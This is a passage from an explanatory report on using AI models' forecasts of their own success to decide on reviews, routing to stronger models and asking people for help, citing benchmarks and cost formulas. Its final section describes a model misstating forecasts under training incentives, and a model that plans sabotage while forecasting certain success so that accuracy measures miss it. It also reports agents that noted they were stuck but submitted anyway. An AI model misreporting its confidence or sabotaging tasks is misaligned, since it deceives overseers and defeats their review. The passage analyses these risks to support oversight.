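If a review costs $100 and a failure costs $1,000, the engineer should pay for a review when the forecast chance of success is below 90%. At a forecast of 72%, the expected loss from relying on the agent is $280, so she should pay for the review. If a failure costs only $200, the threshold is 50% and the expected loss is $56, so she should rely on the agent. If a review costs more than a failure, she should never pay for the review.

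The same rule applies when a person does the whole task instead of checking it, with c as the extra cost of the person's time. Wang and colleagues' threshold for answering or abstaining, λ ÷ (1 + λ), is also this rule, with losses measured in points. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses one point and a wrong answer loses 1 + λ.

Real reviewers miss things. If the reviewer catches only a share r of failures, a review saves r × L on average when the model has failed, and the threshold becomes 1 − c ÷ (rL). With a $100 review, a $1,000 loss and a reviewer who catches half of all failures, it falls from 90% to 80%. A less reliable reviewer should therefore get fewer tasks, because each review is worth less. If the reviewer also rejects a share a of good work, at a cost of W each time, the threshold is:

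(rL − c) ÷ (rL + aW)

Wrongly rejecting one good fix in ten, at $200 each, lowers the threshold a little further, to 77%.

When the reviewer is a stronger model, its reliability varies from task to task. If its chance of success is s, the user should hand over when s − f exceeds c ÷ L. Suppose c ÷ L is 10%, and the first model's chance of success is 95% on an easy task, 50% on a medium one and 5% on a very hard one, while the stronger model's chances are 97%, 85% and 10%. Only the medium task is worth handing over, although the very hard one has the lowest forecast.

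*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that, on competition math and academic questions, passing questions to a stronger model raised accuracy most at intermediate difficulty. It therefore proposes two thresholds, with only the questions between them going to the stronger model. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* instead uses a single threshold, chosen to limit how often the local model keeps a question that it gets wrong but the stronger model would have got right. Questions that both models would get wrong do not count toward this limit, because handing them over would not have helped.

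### The ten tasks again

The ten tasks used earlier to explain the measures show what calibration and resolution each contribute to such decisions. The model succeeded on four tasks, with forecasts of 95%, 90%, 90% and 80%, and failed on six, with forecasts of 90%, 85%, 80%, 80%, 70% and 60%. Suppose a review counts as a loss of 1, a failure counts as a loss of 2 and the reviewer is always right, so the threshold for handing a task over is 50%.

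| Rule | Tasks handed over | Failures let through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts, threshold 50% | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Forecasts lowered by 42 points, threshold 50% | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Original forecasts, cut-off 90% | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Hand over everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Perfect foresight | 6 | 0 | 6 |

With the original forecasts, the user hands over no tasks, and the total cost includes all six failures. Lowering every forecast by 42 points makes the average correct, but the user then hands over nine tasks, including three that the model would have completed. This correction is too large for the highest forecasts. The model completed two of the three tasks forecast at 90%, but their corrected forecast is 48%. Setting each forecast to the success rate at its level would put these three tasks at 67%, and the 50% threshold would then give a cost of 8, the lowest possible with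 this ranking.

Calibration therefore determines whether the threshold falls in the right place. Even with the best threshold, the loss is 2 higher than with perfect foresight, because the forecasts rank one success low and one failure high. Only better resolution could remove that difference.

Often the number of reviews is fixed instead. If the user can hand over five tasks, she picks the five with the lowest forecasts, four of which are failures. The success rate on the remaining tasks is 60%, compared with 40% on the full set. Lowering every forecast by 42 points wouldn't change her selection, because she uses only their order, and a ranking without numbers would work as well. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that a model's choice between two questions could decide which one goes to a person or a larger model.

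### Risk–coverage curves

A user can examine every possible cut-off at once with a risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of tasks the model keeps, and risk is the failure rate among them. For the ten tasks, some of the points on the curve are:

| Coverage | Risk, using the forecasts | Risk, perfect ranking | Risk, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
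| 50% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 40% | 25% | 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Someone who can tolerate a failure rate of 25% could let this model keep 40% of the tasks. Someone with costs in mind can calculate the average cost per task at each point, again with a perfect reviewer:

Cost = c × (1 − coverage) + L × coverage × risk

At 40% coverage, this is 0.6 + 0.2, or 0.8 per task, the minimum found above. The curve does not depend on whether the forecasts are calibrated, but users need outcomes from past tasks to draw it, and it will mislead them if new tasks are harder. It is also affected by the model's success rate, so a model that rarely fails has a low curve even if its forecasts are worthless.

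A model that decides for itself when to abstain picks one point on its curve, which may be a poor one. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' abstention experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an accuracy of 28.2% when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain after rating its confidence, effort and ability, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 41.5%. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 53.2%, because it declined almost none of the questions it would have failed. Its ratings still ranked the questions fairly well, so a user who applied their own cut-off to those ratings could have done much better.

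### Routing questions to a stronger model

A router is software that chooses which model should answer each question. Many routers choose without any input from the models themselves. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes classifiers that make this choice using only an embedding of the question, before any model has answered.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, built a router that uses forecasts from inside the models. They trained linear probes on each model's internal activity at the end of a math question to predict whether the most common of five answers would be right. Their pool held two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning. For each question, the router chose the option with the highest value of:

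Value = forecast chance of success − λ × cost

Cost is on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much accuracy the user will give up to save money.

| Test | GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | Router |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 92% | 92%, at about 70% lower cost |
| AIME 2025 (competition exam) | 93.3% for $1.75 | 93.3% for $1.15 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 94.4% for $2.40 | 94.5% for $0.34 |

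The MATH result is the strongest. It comes from 5,000 test problems, while AIME 2025 has only 30. On GSM8K, the router ended up using one of the small models, which was as accurate as the expensive one, so a user could have made the same saving by comparing average scores. The 70% saving comes from one of many values of λ that the researchers tried, and a user who has to fix λ in advance may save less.

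On MATH, this router did better than one that estimates difficulty from embeddings. The probes also beat a classifier that used only the words of the question, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.68 for GPT-OSS at low reasoning. Their AUROC fell to 0.70 at medium reasoning and 0.64 at high reasoning, while the model's success rate rose from 87% to 92%. These AUROCs are averages over three test sets, including AIME 2025, where the model at high reasoning failed only two problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But on a separate set of 2,975 problems, the correlation between the forecasts and the success rate also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40. Forecasts made before the model answers may therefore be least accurate for models that reason at length, whose attempts cost the most.

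Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiSRouter*, dispensed with the router. They arranged five Qwen2.5 models from smallest to largest and trained each one either to answer a question or to reply "I don't know", which passed it to the next model. In the reinforcement learning stage, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and passing earned:

Reward for passing = (1 − α)^0.5

Here α is the weight the user puts on saving money. If a model has a chance p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p, so it should answer only if p exceeds the reward for passing. This hand-over threshold is 89% when α is 0.2, 71% when α is 0.5, and 45% when α is 0.8. The researchers stated the user's priority in the prompt, so one trained model could work with all three thresholds.

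The results for the middle setting, averaged over seven question sets, were:

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model for everything | 85% | 0.90 |
| Random choice | 67% | 0.46 |
| GraphRouter, which does not consult the models | 77% | 0.46 |
| DiSRouter | 77% | 0.32 |
| Perfect choice | 93% | 0.29 |

DiSRouter matched GraphRouter's accuracy at 30% lower cost. On three unfamiliar question sets, it had 69% accuracy at a cost of 0.43, compared with 64% at 0.49. Its reported costs are slightly too low because Zheng and colleagues count only the cost of the model that finally answers and treat the cost of passing a question along as negligible. Removing two of the five models hardly changed the balance of accuracy and cost, and the remaining models needed no retraining.

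Zheng and colleagues attribute the advantage to self-awareness. On a balanced set of questions, their 7-billion-parameter model was right about whether to answer or pass 80% of the time. A trained Llama model of similar size predicted that model's successes with 71% accuracy, and a much smaller classifier did so with 56%. This gap is far larger than the roughly 0.01 AUROC that Xiao and colleagues' models gained from predicting themselves. The difference may come from training, since Zheng and colleagues trained their model in two stages. Training the Llama model in the same two stages would show how much of the gap comes from self-knowledge.

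Asking a model to decide how a task should be handled can fail completely if the model hasn't been trained to make that decision. In *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), a model compared two responses and could first choose whether to turn on its reasoning. It did not usefully distinguish the comparisons that needed reasoning from those that didn't, and a trained router did better.

Waiting for the model's answer gives the user more information but uses compute to generate that answer. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) passed a model's low-confidence answers to a GPT model, which raised accuracy on one test from 89.6% to 92.7%. Passing on answers at random raised it only to 90.2%, so most of the gain came from choosing which answers to pass on. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that the token probabilities of certain small models were equally concentrated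 for right and wrong answers, so no threshold could separate them. A forecast made while the model reads the question can add almost no compute, because the model can go on to answer if the score is high. *IntroLM* (2026) proposes a router that works this way.

### Whether agents ask for help when they need it

An agent can also start a task, notice that it is missing information and ask a person for it, which is called escalation. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this on 300 software and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each, such as what counts as a "quick" pit stop in a question about racing. The agent could question a simulated person, who answered only questions that targeted one of these gaps. The benchmark includes only tasks that reference models almost never passed without asking.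 A task counts as passed if at least one of three runs succeeds.

| Model | Database: full information | Database: must ask | Database: gaps found | Software: full information | Software: must ask | Software: gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
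| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |

The pass rates understate the agents' willingness to ask. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, but to pass a task it had to find every gap in it. If it had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in 14% of runs, and in at least one of three runs 36% of the time, which is close to its actual pass rate of 39%.

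The agents could not have asked most of these questions in advance. Claude found 61% of the gaps in the database task when it had access to the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A forecast made before starting will likewise miss problems that only appear during the work.

Agents sometimes noticed a problem but did not ask about it, which in Nelson and Narens's terms is a failure of control rather than monitoring. In 45% of the Claude failures that the researchers' automated judge classed as alignment failures, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway.

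Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. The trained model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks helped on software tasks, and vice versa. The evaluation used only 30 tasks of each kind. Every task contained gaps, so the model never had to recognize a task it could complete without help.

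Newer models do much better on this benchmark. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard gave Muse Wonder 1.0 a score of 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra 65.3. The scores are unlabelled, but their error margins are consistent with the percentage passed out of about 300 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38 on the leaderboard but passed only 24% of the tasks in the original experiment, so the procedure has probably changed. Even so, Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high as Opus 4.6 on the leaderboard. Some of that difference may reflect greater skill at the tasks, but a model that rarely asked questions could hardly have passed three-quarters of them.

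Results that cover only failures or only successes are easy to misread. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) examined 62 episodes of a science game that GPT-5.6 Sol passed with full instructions and failed when part of them was missing. In 59 of the failed attempts, the model asked nothing. But an agent that asked the right question received the full instructions and usually had a good chance of passing, so looking only at failures leaves out most of the cases in which it asked. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 successful runs in which four agents had to identify an item from an ambiguous request. In 69 of them, the agent chose correctly without resolving the ambiguity, so success doesn't show that the agent had no need to ask.

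Agents may also ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had simulated users describe 74 web tasks in their own words, often leaving out requirements. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had omitted. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not restore its performance. In 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent had attempted a requirement that the user did mention but got it wrong. Having the option to ask for clarification can even do harm. In one case in *Drift-Bench* (2026), an agent with that option gave up after an error without asking anything, while the same agent without it carried on and succeeded.

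Data from real use are encouraging but less specific. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Anthropic sees this as a sign of some calibration, but cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

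The data don't show whether the agent would have failed the tasks it asked about. Complex tasks also involve more choices, and the most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice of approaches (35%), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request and 12% were to ask for missing credentials or access. An agent could stop for any of these reasons just by recognizing that a task is complex or underspecified. A direct test would run every task once without help and once with help available, then compare how often the agent asks for help on tasks it failed alone and on tasks it completed alone. Ackerman's Delegate Game does much the same for single questions.

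### What a weak forecast saves a reviewer

Kaddour and colleagues' forecasts of software repairs had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64. To see how useful such forecasts are, suppose an agent succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks, a perfect reviewer checks the tasks with the lowest forecasts first, and the forecasts for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Failures caught in 50 reviews | Reviews needed to catch 18 of the 20 failures |
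|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 84 |
| 0.8 | 17 | 61 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 42 |

With an AUROC of 0.6, the reviewer avoids about six reviews out of 90. This may be worthwhile if the forecasts take almost no resources to produce, but she still has to review most of the work.

The threshold rule leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose an agent completes 35% of its tasks, as GPT-5.2-Codex did in that study, and its forecasts have been perfectly recalibrated. With an AUROC of 0.6, about 95% of the forecasts would lie between 21% and 52%. If a failure costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold is 90% and the user should have every task reviewed. If it costs 1.2 times as much, the threshold is 17% and she should have almost none reviewed. The forecasts can change her decision only when the threshold falls within their range. Even in the most favorable case, where reviewing everything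 and reviewing nothing cost the same, they would lower her total costs by only about 5%.

### Errors that a model and its copies share

A second copy of the model is an inexpensive reviewer, but it may miss the same failures as the first. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of failures. If two reviewers miss failures independently, the second catches 60% of those the first missed, leaving 16% undetected. If they miss exactly the same failures, 40% remain undetected, however many copies the user adds.

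The threshold formula for an imperfect reviewer also treats r, the share of failures caught, as constant. When the reviewer is a copy of the model, r is probably lowest on the errors that matter most. If the model consistently treats a false claim as true, it will forecast success and make the mistake, and the copy will find nothing wrong. The forecast and the review would then tend to catch and miss the same failures.

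Models from different companies can also make the same errors. The three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study usually made the same prediction before starting a task, and it was usually wrong, so their agreement was no reason to skip a review. Running tests on the patch would be more informative than another model's prediction, because test results don't depend on the models' predictions.

### Forecasts that have consequences

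In most of the experiments described so far, a model's forecast had no consequences for the model. When a forecast decides who gets the task, training can reward a model for misstating it. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for misstating a probability is the square of the difference between the stated and true values, so a model with a 70% chance of success loses only 0.01 on average by stating 80%. Suppose the user hands over every task with a forecast below 80%, and the model receives a bonus for each task it keeps. Any bonus above 0.01 outweighs the penalty for that exaggeration, and a bonus of 0.09 would offset an exaggeration of up to 30 points. The ordinary reward for completing tasks can act as such a bonus, because a model receives no reward for tasks that are handed over.

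Training can also teach a model to forecast failure too often. If it penalizes failed attempts heavily but not handovers, the model does best by forecasting failure whenever it is in doubt. The usual records would not show this, because nobody learns whether the model would have completed the tasks it handed over. The user can find out by having the model attempt a random sample of those tasks. To encourage accurate forecasts, developers could also score them on tasks where the forecast doesn't affect who does the work.

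These incentives require no intent to deceive. A model with a reason to misreport would be harder to deal with, because the measures of accuracy assume that each forecast is the model's best estimate. A model that planned to sabotage a task could forecast success with certainty. If it did this on five of 10,000 tasks, 1,000 of which failed, its AUROC would change by at most 0.005. Good average accuracy therefore doesn't protect against rare, deliberate misreports. Better self-knowledge would make such misreports easier, and would also help people misuse models, including for the cyberattacks that concerned Barkan and colleagues.

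Protection against sabotage has to come from checks that don't depend on the model's forecast. If a person reviews a random 10% of all tasks and recognizes sabotage on sight, the chance of catching at least one of five sabotaged tasks is 41%. That is too low where a single failure would be disastrous. If an undetected failure costs as much as 1,000 reviews, skipping a review is worthwhile only when the task has more than a 99.9% chance of success. No model discussed here has been shown to forecast that precisely, so the user should have every task reviewed.
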